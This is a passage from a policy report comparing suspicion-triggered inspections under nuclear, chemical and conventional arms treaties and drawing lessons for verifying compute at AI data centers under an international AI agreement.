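Researchers could also look for violators that changed their methods to avoid inspection. A state that feared a challenge inspection would prefer small batches, mobile storage and chemicals with civilian uses. Syria's reliance on chlorine fits this pattern, but it had also just given up its declared stocks of other agents, so it may have used chlorine because that was what it had left.

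A first challenge inspection would provide a more direct test. If other members with suspicious sites then amended their declarations or closed plants, while members without such sites changed nothing, fear of inspection would probably be the reason. The parties to an AI agreement could gather such evidence without waiting decades if they chose some inspections by public random draw. Inspections would then take place even if no government was willing to make an accusation, and researchers could compare how states behaved when the odds of a visit were high and when they were low.

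## Inspections made on suspicion: nuclear safeguards, Iraq and European arms treaties

No state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under other agreements suspicion has led to demands for access or to visits. The best-known cases involve the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the inspectors who searched Iraq before the 2003 war. In Europe, treaties on conventional forces made inspections at a day or two's notice so routine that few people outside the armed forces noticed them.

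### Special inspections in Romania and North Korea

States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations. These checks are called safeguards. Until the early 1990s they covered little beyond declared material, which allowed Iraq to run a secret weapons program while under inspection.

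A special inspection is the agency's strongest tool for finding what a state has not declared. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, its director general can request access to further sites, including undeclared ones. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can rule that access is "essential and urgent", which legally obliges the state to grant it.

The board reaffirmed this shortly after the discovery in Iraq, but according to a 1997 article in the IAEA's own bulletin, some states wanted no "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material, and using other countries' intelligence was politically sensitive. The board also said that special inspections should be rare. Heinonen (2010), who had just stepped down as the agency's head of safeguards, argues in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that governments misread this. In his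 view, special inspections should be rare because most states cooperate, but the agency should still use them whenever it reaches an impasse. By 2010 the agency had attempted only two special inspections, and no later one is publicly known.

Romania itself requested the first special inspection. In May 1992, its new government told the IAEA that scientists under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceausescu had secretly carried out small plutonium experiments in 1985, and asked inspectors to verify this. According to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards*, a 2020 study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the IAEA's board reported the breach to the UN Security Council "for information purposes" and took no further action. We can learn little from this case about inspecting an unwilling state, because the report came from a government that was glad to expose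 its predecessor.

North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992, and inspectors soon found that its plutonium and nuclear waste didn't match. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that the agency's analysis pointed to undeclared plutonium, so inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to store the waste, but North Korea refused. After months of unsatisfactory answers, Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection in February 1993, and the board ruled that access was essential and urgent. North Korea refused again and announced that it would leave the treaty. On April 1 the board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

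Because inspectors couldn't examine the waste, the board could not establish how much plutonium was missing. But it could establish from North Korea's refusal that the country had broken its obligation to let the agency check. Refusal is weak evidence on its own, as the Iraqi case described earlier suggests. It counted for more in North Korea because inspectors already had a laboratory result that they could not explain without access.

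The finding didn't get inspectors into the waste sites. In 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor without the checks that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made. A deal with the United States that October froze the reactor in return for a promise of two civilian ones. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Two-stage verification had produced a warning within a year of the first declaration, but other governments had no response that would stop the program.

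### The inspection nobody demanded in Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States had information that it was a nuclear reactor but withheld this from the IAEA for more than half a year. Syria allowed a visit in June 2008, and samples from the site contained particles of processed uranium. For years afterward Syria refused to allow a second visit or access to three other sites that foreign intelligence had linked to the reactor.

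Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, considered Syria a textbook case for a special inspection. The agency's director general had said that countries, like people, are innocent until proven guilty. They replied that a state, unlike a suspect in a police investigation, can halt the investigation by denying access. They wanted the agency's board to treat a refusal as non-compliance but to hold back sanctions if Syria then cooperated, even if the building turned out to have been a reactor. From 2009 the United States also pressed for a special inspection, but the next director general, Yukiya Amano, never requested one.

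Hibbs (2011) gives several reasons in *Syria and the IAEA*. Syria was thought to have removed the evidence, so a visit that found nothing would vindicate Syria and damage the agency. Western governments hoped for a peace settlement between Syria and Israel. Some board members didn't want to distract attention from Iran, and others were dismayed that Israel had bombed the site before the agency could see it. Acton and colleagues add that the crisis with North Korea had made the agency reluctant to ask again.

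Two of these fears depended on opposite responses from Syria, which would have had to refuse an inspection to repeat the North Korean crisis and accept one to produce a damaging clean result. Once Syria had cleaned up the sites, a refusal might have served the agency better than a visit, because the board could have treated the refusal as a breach.

In June 2011 the board found Syria in non-compliance without a special inspection, after Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Bashar al-Assad let an agency team visit the bombed site before his government fell in 2024, and the team's samples indicated that uranium had been there (Davenport, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, 2026). His successors then agreed to give inspectors unrestricted access. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports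 that the agency has now confirmed that the building was an almost complete reactor and that Syria had made fuel for it. Inspectors also saw workers unearth 73 tonnes of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, at a site Syria had never declared. The board closed the case on September 9, 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*, 2026).

The intelligence about the reactor was therefore correct, and so was the agency's cautious judgment. It is less certain that a special inspection in 2009 would have found the uranium, because public accounts do not establish whether Syria was then keeping it at one of the three suspected sites.

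### Complementary access

The agency now has a milder way to visit places outside its routine inspections. In 1997 it adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force. The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access", usually at 24 hours' notice, to check that a declaration is complete or to resolve a question about it. At a place the state hasn't declared, they start by taking environmental samples. The agency can use this access without a board vote and without saying that the state has done anything wrong.

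Baker notes that investigating a suspect site is politically much easier under these protocols. Figures from Hiroshima for Peace, a project that tracks nuclear disarmament, support this. The project counts 140 complementary accesses in the year to June 2022, alongside 2,262 ordinary inspections, though most of the 140 were probably routine checks rather than responses to suspicion.

In Iran, complementary access showed that a serious suspicion was well founded but did not resolve it. In 2019 the agency asked about possible undeclared nuclear material at four locations and gave Iran detailed information about its reasons. Inspectors visited three of the four in 2019 and 2020 and, according to a later statement by the IAEA's director general, found man-made uranium particles at all three. But they couldn't tell from the particles what the uranium had been for or where it had gone, and in February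 2021 Iran stopped applying its protocol. The agency spent years asking for explanations. In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

South Korea's case is slight evidence that this kind of access deters violations. Its protocol took effect in February 2004, and when it submitted its first declaration under the protocol that August, it admitted that its scientists had enriched milligrams of uranium in 2000 without reporting it. The government may have confessed because it expected inspectors to find out. UNIDIR also points out that none of the eight states the agency had reported for breaches by 2020 had a protocol in force at the time, but a state that plans to cheat has good reason not to sign, which weakens this evidence.

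### How the agency decides what is suspicious

The IAEA draws on three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and material from other sources, such as satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and tips from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Software gathers news and publications twice a day, and analysts check each item by hand. The agency then compares all three kinds. In North Korea, inspectors' samples contradicted the state's declaration. In Syria, the first sign of a secret site came from foreign intelligence. UNIDIR says this is usual for secret sites, because finding them generally takes intelligence capabilities that the agency lacks.

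Officials first record a mismatch as a discrepancy. If it involves roughly enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, they classify it as a possible anomaly and tell the director general. In either case, the state gets a chance to explain before anyone accuses it. These steps resemble the series of thresholds suggested earlier.

The agency also estimates how long each state would need to produce material for a weapon by each possible route. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that routes taking under two years receive the most attention, and that inspectors use complementary access to look for steps a state might take in secret. An AI inspectorate could similarly estimate how quickly each state could assemble 70,000 undeclared chips, given its imports, factories and spare power.

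Even with all this information, the agency often can't rule out hidden activity. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for declared material. But governments do trust what the agency finds. In the eight cases UNIDIR reviewed, no member openly disputed the technical findings, even when members disagreed about what to do. By contrast, Russia attacked the impartiality of the chemical weapons inspectors in Syria.

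### Sites named by foreign intelligence in Iraq

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. The Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere, and the United States was threatening to invade. The inspectors chose their own targets, without a vote or a formal request from another state. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, and a UN commission, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far* records that in the first 11 weeks UNMOVIC made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where his teams were going.

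These visits were an unusually direct test of the quality of foreign intelligence. By January 2003 inspectors had visited 13 sites that American and British agencies had identified as major "facilities of concern". Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* compared the intelligence reports with UN records and found no sign of revived weapons work at any of the 13 sites. If inspectors would have recognized such work, 13 clean visits imply with 95% confidence that no more than about 21% of sites chosen in this way were in violation. Intelligence did lead to one useful discovery, at a private home where inspectors found documents on uranium enrichment. Elsewhere it led to ordinary munitions or to nothing.

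The inspectors found some violations. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists 72 prohibited missiles that they saw destroyed. It also lists 231 illegal missile engines, although Iraq had declared importing only 131. The inspectors also found a few empty chemical munitions. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and the IAEA found no evidence of a nuclear weapons program.

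None of this persuaded the American and British governments, partly because much of the dispute was about old stocks rather than particular sites. In February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against concluding that the chemicals existed but said he couldn't exclude it either, according to UNMOVIC's text of the speech. Iraq could have opened every building and still been unable to prove that it had destroyed old stocks years before.

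The governments' view of the inspections mattered even more. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* suggests that judgments of Iraqi compliance may have depended less on evidence than on assumptions about how well inspections worked. For example, a government might start out 90% sure that a country has banned weapons. If it thinks inspectors would have an independent 30% chance of finding proof at each of 13 named sites in a guilty country, 13 visits that find nothing should cut its confidence to 8%. If it thinks a guilty country would have an 80% chance of emptying all 13 sites before inspectors arrived, the same visits should cut its confidence only to 88%.

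A government that holds the second view will learn almost nothing from inspections, however many it demands. American-led teams searched Iraq after the invasion and found no stockpiles, so the inspectors' results had been a better guide than the intelligence. An AI agreement could require a state requesting an inspection to write down beforehand what it expects inspectors to find and how sure it is that they would find it. The state could still reject a clean result, but it would be harder for it to decide afterward that the inspection could never have found anything.

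### Short-notice visits in Europe

The Stockholm Document of 1986, agreed by 35 states in Europe and North America, required them to announce large military exercises in advance. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection of a suspicious area, and the other state couldn't refuse. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for up to 48 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

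American officers made the first inspection in August 1987, eight months after the rules took effect, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Dozens more followed by the end of 1990. The Vienna Document, which replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, kept the quota of three and added visits to check what states had reported about their military units. In a typical year before the pandemic, members made roughly 100 visits. Although the original rules referred to doubts about compliance, requesting an inspection soon stopped implying an accusation, and officers planned inspections much as they planned training.

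The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990 by the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Each state had to accept a quota of inspections based on how many units and sites it declared. Once the main reductions were over, the quota was 15% a year, so a state with 200 declared units would receive up to 30 visits. Inspectors could also ask to inspect an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometers, but these challenge inspections were capped at 23% of the ordinary quota, or about seven visits in this example. A state couldn't refuse a visit to a declared site, but it could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. Inspectors made several thousand visits under the treaty.

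Russia had to accept only three Vienna Document inspections a year, and other states tended to use them up early, leaving none for suspicions that arose later. Published thresholds also encouraged evasion. The Vienna Document requires a state to invite observers to most exercises of 13,000 troops or more. For a major exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700, a figure that Western governments considered far too low. The two 45-megawatt halls described earlier pose the same problem.

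The system broke down in stages. Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it. In early 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, Russia turned away Vienna Document inspectors, citing the pandemic. It didn't answer Ukraine's formal request for an explanation that February, and it invaded two weeks later. Satellites had shown the buildup for months, but the inspections worked only while Russia was willing to accept them.

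### Why some rights are used and others are not

The table compares the rights discussed so far that states or inspectors could actually have used.

| Right | Does a request imply an accusation? | Yearly limit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Yes | None | Never |
| IAEA special inspection | Yes, unless the state invites it | None | Two requests, one refused |
| IAEA complementary access | Usually not | None | 140 in one year |
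| Stockholm and Vienna inspections | Formally at first, but not in practice | Three per state | Dozens a year |
| Conventional forces treaty, declared sites | No | 15% of declared units | Thousands in total |

Reciprocity doesn't explain the difference. Members of the chemical convention can all inspect one another but never do, while the IAEA regularly uses complementary access in states that have no right to inspect anyone. Quotas aren't necessary for regular use either, since complementary access has none. They probably helped in Europe, where unused inspections expired at the end of the year and a state could accept three visits without worrying that many more would follow.

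Lower stakes are a more serious explanation. An unannounced exercise in 1988 might have led to a diplomatic protest, while a hidden reactor can lead to sanctions or an air strike. But the stakes are similar for special inspections and complementary access, because the same agency uses both to look for the same violations. It has used complementary access, which carries no accusation, far more often. The comparison is imperfect because most complementary access takes place in cooperative states. Still, inspectors reached three suspected sites in Iran, which was not cooperative, without a special inspection.

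The most systematic data come from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, whose database covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) finds that international bodies carry out 21% of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that involve challenges. About 43% of the mechanisms run by such bodies include a challenge, compared with 5% of those in which states inspect each other directly. The paper concludes that an institution's credibility matters in adversarial cases. That may be true, but the data count the challenge rights written into agreements, whether or not anyone has used them.

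Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on the same database and argue that an AI treaty shouldn't depend on one state being willing to accuse another. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. The case of Syria's reactor supports this, and also shows that leaving the decision to an international official isn't enough. Amano could have requested a special inspection without waiting for a state to make an accusation, but he declined in order to protect the agency's reputation, a concern that wouldn't influence an automatic rule.

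A less confrontational option is to hide visits prompted by suspicion among routine ones. Suppose inspectors in the running example use four of their 20 yearly visits on the strongest flags and draw the other 16 at random from all 2,000 sites, without revealing which are which. Four visits in five would then be random, so a visit would no longer amount to a public accusation. But the chance of visiting a given violator would fall from 84% to about 63%. That is a large loss if states would have accepted 20 inspections based on suspicion, but the mix is still better than a right to such inspections that they never use.

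This evidence comes from a few regimes, and states didn't choose their rules at random. They may have accepted routine visits in Europe because the Cold War was ending and they had less to hide, in which case goodwill led to the inspections rather than resulting from them. The record also leaves out suspicions that governments settled in private. It is good evidence that inspections can become routine between former enemies, but weaker evidence that the same rules would work between the United States and China while both are racing to build more powerful AI.

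## Harassment: bad-faith requests and the safeguards against them

A government racing to build more powerful AI might request an inspection to interrupt work at a rival's data center, see what is inside, or make the rival look guilty, rather than to check compliance. Negotiators can add safeguards against this, such as votes, quotas and charges for visits that find nothing. But an honest government will also send inspectors to many compliant sites, because only about 4% of flags in the running example are correct. Penalizing every visit that finds nothing could therefore stop the honest requests that the agreement depends on.

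### Kinds of abuse

A state that wants to disrupt a rival can request an inspection that forces the rival to halt machines, prepare buildings and escort inspectors for days. Such requests can also tie up the inspection body. In the fictional case that Tucker's workshop discussed, one visit by 30 inspectors would have used so much of the OPCW's money that it had to cut routine inspections of chemical plants. A violator could exploit this by requesting pointless inspections in other countries.

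A state that wants secrets will request inspections of the sites that hold them, even when the evidence of a violation is weak. It can also spy during an inspection it requested for honest reasons.

A bad-faith request can discredit a rival even if a vote stops the inspection, because the accusation does harm as soon as it becomes public. If the inspection goes ahead, a clean report weeks later may attract less attention than the accusation did.

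A state can also act in bad faith by calling a sound request harassment so that it can refuse. In 2002 John Bolton complained that some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were wrongly portraying challenge inspections as an abuse of political power. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada recounts in Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, that India compared a challenge inspection to entering another person's house and warned against making such inspections routine before members had dealt with the risk of abuse. Claims of harassment are hard to judge because a warning like India's could be an excuse but is also a reasonable worry.

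A 1998 American law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so Asada concludes that any use of this power would breach it.

### What American intelligence did in Iraq

The best-documented abuse involved UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. Iraqi security units were hiding evidence, so UNSCOM wanted to listen to their communications. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that the United States intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed.

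The Clinton administration confirmed that it had intercepted these messages and said UNSCOM had asked for the help. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that American officials gave the commission's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, quote officials who called the additional intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' work. The officials also blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its president.

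A separate operation, if it took place, was a much clearer abuse. According to a March 1999 Washington Post report, summarized in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians hid antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM reportedly didn't know about this, and the messages were unrelated to banned weapons. The report relied on unnamed American officials. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but wouldn't comment on whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge.

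Other claims have less support. Newspapers reported that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM helped American forces choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. An article on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (1999) alleges that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies. It also notes that accounts of the American spying disagreed badly. The New York Times described one CIA agent setting up an automatic listening device, while Time described several military intelligence officers planting bugs.

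The administration's admissions alone show that a government can help an inspection body and collect intelligence for itself at the same time. They don't show that the United States requested inspections on a pretext. American suspicions of Iraq were genuine, so a rule against unfounded requests would not have prevented the intelligence collection. The revelations badly damaged UNSCOM, which never returned to Iraq, but Iraq had stopped the inspections months earlier.

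### Iran's complaints about leaks

Iran has complained for two decades that the IAEA fails to protect its secrets. In September 2005 it protested that Western media were publishing the agency's confidential reports before the board met, and asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attacks on Iranian sites. It renewed the complaint in a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The letter quotes Iran's safeguards agreement, which forbids the agency from giving inspection information to any state, except for specific information it may give its board. Iran also argued that the director general's reports contained far more technical detail than necessary.

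The complaint about leaked reports is clearly justified. The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a confidential report that the agency had sent to its members the same day. But many governments receive these reports, and any of them could be the source. A leaked report is also very different from inspection data in the hands of military planners.

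Iran's more serious accusations remain unproven. In 2011 it said the agency had made Iranian scientists targets for assassination by printing their names in a report (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). In June 2025 Iranian media released documents that supposedly showed the agency working with Israel. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that one appeared to be a plan for a university panel discussion, and The Jerusalem Post judged that the documents fell short of Iran's claims. Both outlets are Israeli and have little sympathy for Iran, but a plan for a panel discussion would be weak evidence of collusion regardless of who reported it.

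The accusations continued in 2026. IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reported Iran's claim that earlier breaches of confidentiality had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear facilities. In November, Iran's nuclear chief accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)). Iran's foreign ministry blamed American and European pressure for the leaks to the press (Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026)).

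In May 2025 the IAEA told its members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Confidentiality rules therefore have to protect the inspectors as well as the inspected state, because a state that learns what inspectors suspect will know what to hide.

Iran's conduct since the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025 could be reverse abuse or self-defense. It has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't verify what happened to its near-weapons-grade uranium. When the agency reported this in June 2026, a deputy foreign minister told it not to turn a technical report into a "tool of political pressure" (Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*). In November Iran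 refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening new attacks. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. At the end of the month it was still rejecting inspection demands and wanted the strikes condemned, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

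A state hiding uranium would behave this way, but so would one that expected an inspection report to guide the next air strike. Iran let inspectors into its Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, since Iran had less to hide or lose there.

### Fears in the American ratification debate

When the US Senate debated the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, opponents warned that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets from American companies. The chemical industry's main trade association shared some of this concern, but it had helped negotiators design protections and supported ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with conditions that included a ban on sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories.

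Opponents also tried to make one ton of chemical agent the standard for a militarily significant violation, even though inspectors would need more access, not less, to detect that amount. Asada describes this as one of several "killer conditions" intended to block approval. The Senate eventually struck it out.

The opponents predicted abuse before the convention took effect. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection since, so their fears about such visits remain untested. Those fears still led to the American restrictions, which other members can cite when they want exceptions of their own.

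These cases prove that a government used inspections to gather intelligence and that confidential reports leak. None is a proven case of a state requesting an inspection purely to disrupt or discredit another state. Such requests may be rare because states have seldom had a usable right to make them.

### Charging the requesting state

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must not make unfounded requests for inspections. After an inspection, the Executive Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one. That state and the inspected state may both take part in the review. If the council finds abuse, it considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs. Asada suggests that this rule may influence whether states make requests.

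A simpler rule would charge the requesting state for every visit that finds nothing. Suppose that a confirmed violation is worth B to an honest requester, and that an empty visit costs it F. If the chance of a violation is p and inspectors always recognize one, a request is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (B + F)

With B = 10 and F = 1, the chance that a flag is right has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%. An honest government would therefore not request a visit over a flag that is right only 4% of the time, even if the harm from a missed violation would have justified one.

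A state acting in bad faith doesn't expect to find a violation, so it requests an inspection whenever the disruption, secrets or publicity is worth more to it than F.

| Charge for an empty visit (F) | Chance of a violation an honest requester needs | Bad-faith requests the charge stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | Those worth less than 0.3 |
| 1 | 9% | Those worth less than 1 |
| 3 | 23% | Those worth less than 3 |
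| 10 | 50% | Those worth less than 10 |

A charge low enough to permit the 4% flag would stop only trivial harassment. The rule is even harder on honest requesters when inspectors miss violations, because they then also pay for visits to guilty sites, which could include any that a violator cleaned quickly enough. If inspectors recognize only 30% of violations, as in the earlier chemical weapons example, a charge of 1 raises the required chance from 9% to 30%.

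Charging only for proven bad faith works much better in principle than a flat charge. Suppose the charge is 5, and a review identifies half of all bad-faith requests but wrongly flags as bad faith 2% of honest requests that find nothing. The expected charge is then 2.5 for a bad-faith request and 0.1 for an honest request that finds nothing, so an honest requester needs only a 1% chance of a violation to justify a visit. A flat charge of 2.5 would deter bad-faith requests equally well but raise the honest requester's threshold to 20%.

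The advantage disappears if reviewers vote with their allies or can't judge motives. In the scenario at Tucker's workshop, the United States relied on an intercepted telephone call, infrared images of work at night, and an American pediatrician's account of what an unnamed plant worker had told her. If inspectors had found nothing, opponents could have dismissed this evidence as gossip. If requesters wrote down their expectations before a visit, as proposed earlier, reviewers could judge the request by what the requesting state knew when it asked.

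A financial charge that a small country could barely afford would also do little to deter very rich states such as the United States or China. Suspending the right to request inspections, as the test ban treaty allows in cases of abuse, would be harder for a large power to ignore.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Abuse it limits | Effect on honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed to approve a visit | Disruption and spying by states with few allies | Can stop many, especially from isolated states |
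| Large majority needed to block a visit | Only the most obvious abuse | Stops very few |
| Review afterward, with penalties for proven abuse | Repeated abuse | Small if the review is fair |
| Charge for every empty visit | Abuse worth less than the charge | Stops those based on weaker flags |
| Quota | The total amount of disruption | Stops some once the quota is full |
| Neutral inspectors | Spying by the requesting state | Little, and their findings are easier to trust |
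| Managed access | Spying | Lets them proceed, but inspectors miss more |

A vote before the visit works only as well as the voters' evidence and impartiality allow. A state with many allies could win approval for a request meant to harass, while an isolated state with a strong remote warning sign could be refused. Under the chemical convention, a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to block it, which avoids most of this problem but stops few abusive requests. Even when a vote blocks a visit, it cannot withdraw an accusation that is already public.

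States could make requests less accusatory. In 1989 Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections for the chemical convention, which a state could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries rejected the idea, partly because they didn't want more inspections of their industrial sites. In 2000 South Africa suggested a similar technical visit to clear up uncertainties. Asada proposes that a state start by inspecting a friendly one. This would make the next request less shocking, but it wouldn't stop a hostile government from announcing its suspicions to the press.

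A quota limits the damage from harassment, but bad-faith requests can still use up visits that honest states need. If other states waste half of the 20 visits in the running example, the chance of detection falls from 41% to about 20%, which is barely enough to deter a violator whose penalty is four times its gain. A violator's allies could waste visits deliberately by requesting them at harmless sites. Limiting how many requests each state can make would reduce this risk, unless several allies acted together.

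Using neutral inspectors is a safeguard against spying, the best-documented abuse of inspections. After the revelations of spying through UNSCOM, a UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. But neutral staff wouldn't have found antennas hidden inside their own equipment. Inspectors could bring several identical instruments and let the host choose one to take apart. They would also need enough expertise and money of their own to avoid depending on one government's intelligence service the way UNSCOM did.

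Managed access makes spying less rewarding without requiring anyone to judge the requester's motives. But a violator can use the same covers and closed doors as an honest host. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this by having inspectors report how well the host cooperated. If a host refuses access to one room but offers a convincing alternative, it is probably protecting a legitimate secret, but it deserves more suspicion if it rejects every alternative.

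Neutral inspectors and penalties for proven abuse mainly deter bad-faith requesters, provided that the reviewers are fair. Approval votes, tight quotas and charges for every visit that finds no violation also block honest requests, and the charges most discourage those based on weaker warning signs. Managed access lets honest requests go ahead but makes the visits less informative, so it is worth accepting only if inspectors can still recognize a large violation.

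### Why AI sites raise the stakes

A suspected AI site may contain a finished model, which a thief could use almost at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. A state that copied it would need only enough chips to run it, whereas a competitor that stole documents from a chemical plant might save years of research but would still have to build a plant. The site may also hold a company's secret training methods or a government's classified military software.

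This makes charging much less useful. If stealing a model were worth as much to a bad-faith requester as confirming a violation is to an honest one, the charge would have to be at least B. An honest state would then make a request only if the chance of a violation were at least 50%, and almost no flag based on remote signs alone would be strong enough to show that.

Disruption would also be expensive. Suppose computing time costs $2 per chip per hour. Halting the 70,000 chips in the building by the river for 84 hours, the normal limit on a chemical challenge inspection, would cost about $12 million. A company in a close race might care more about the lost days than about the money. Inspectors could reduce the loss by inspecting one hall at a time, but this would give a violator time to move files or equipment between halls.

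Information about the building can be dangerous too. An inspector who learns where the power enters, which cooling pumps have no backup and how the guards work would know how to disable the site. The owner of a large data center would easily understand Iran's fear that inspection data could help an attacker.

Neutral inspectors may be hard to recruit, because many of the people who understand these systems work for companies and governments that would profit from a site's secrets. Refusals to allow an inspection would also be harder to judge, since nearly every large AI site has real secrets to protect.

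Iran's safeguards agreement lets the IAEA examine especially sensitive design information on Iranian premises, without taking a copy away. A similar rule would help at AI sites. Inspectors could read chip serial numbers, check them against sales records on a computer that never leaves the building, and take out only the number of undeclared chips. The host would keep its records available in case anyone disputed the count.

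## Inspection rules proposed for suspected AI sites

Researchers, not governments, have written the proposals for inspecting suspected AI sites, and most give only general principles. The most detailed is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a notice period and a yearly quota. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, in an outline published by Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre in June 2026. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence but didn't set out to write treaty rules, so the gaps in their column are less surprising.

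| Question | Scher and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may raise a suspicion? | Any member, or the treaty body's analysts | An automatic alarm, or any member | Whoever is checking compliance |
| What evidence counts? | "Credible information", undefined | Anomalies in data on power, chip exports and cloud use | Any inconclusive finding, including from informants and intelligence |
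| Who approves? | The Executive Council, by consensus | Nobody, if an alarm triggers the visit; otherwise blank | Blank |
| How soon is access due? | 24 hours after the council calls for it | Blank | Blank |
| How many visits? | 20 a year on each member's territory | Blank | Blank |
| Who inspects? | People whom both states accept | Staff of a new international body | Blank |
| What does refusal mean? | A breach of duty, but the penalty is blank | Blank | Others may presume a violation, or the agreement may make refusal a breach |

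None of the three puts a number on how strong a suspicion must be.

### The draft treaty's procedure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. Under Article X, any member may request a challenge inspection. Analysts at the treaty's technical body, who would collect intelligence and tips from members, can also bring a case to the Executive Council, so a state doesn't always have to make the accusation. The council can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.

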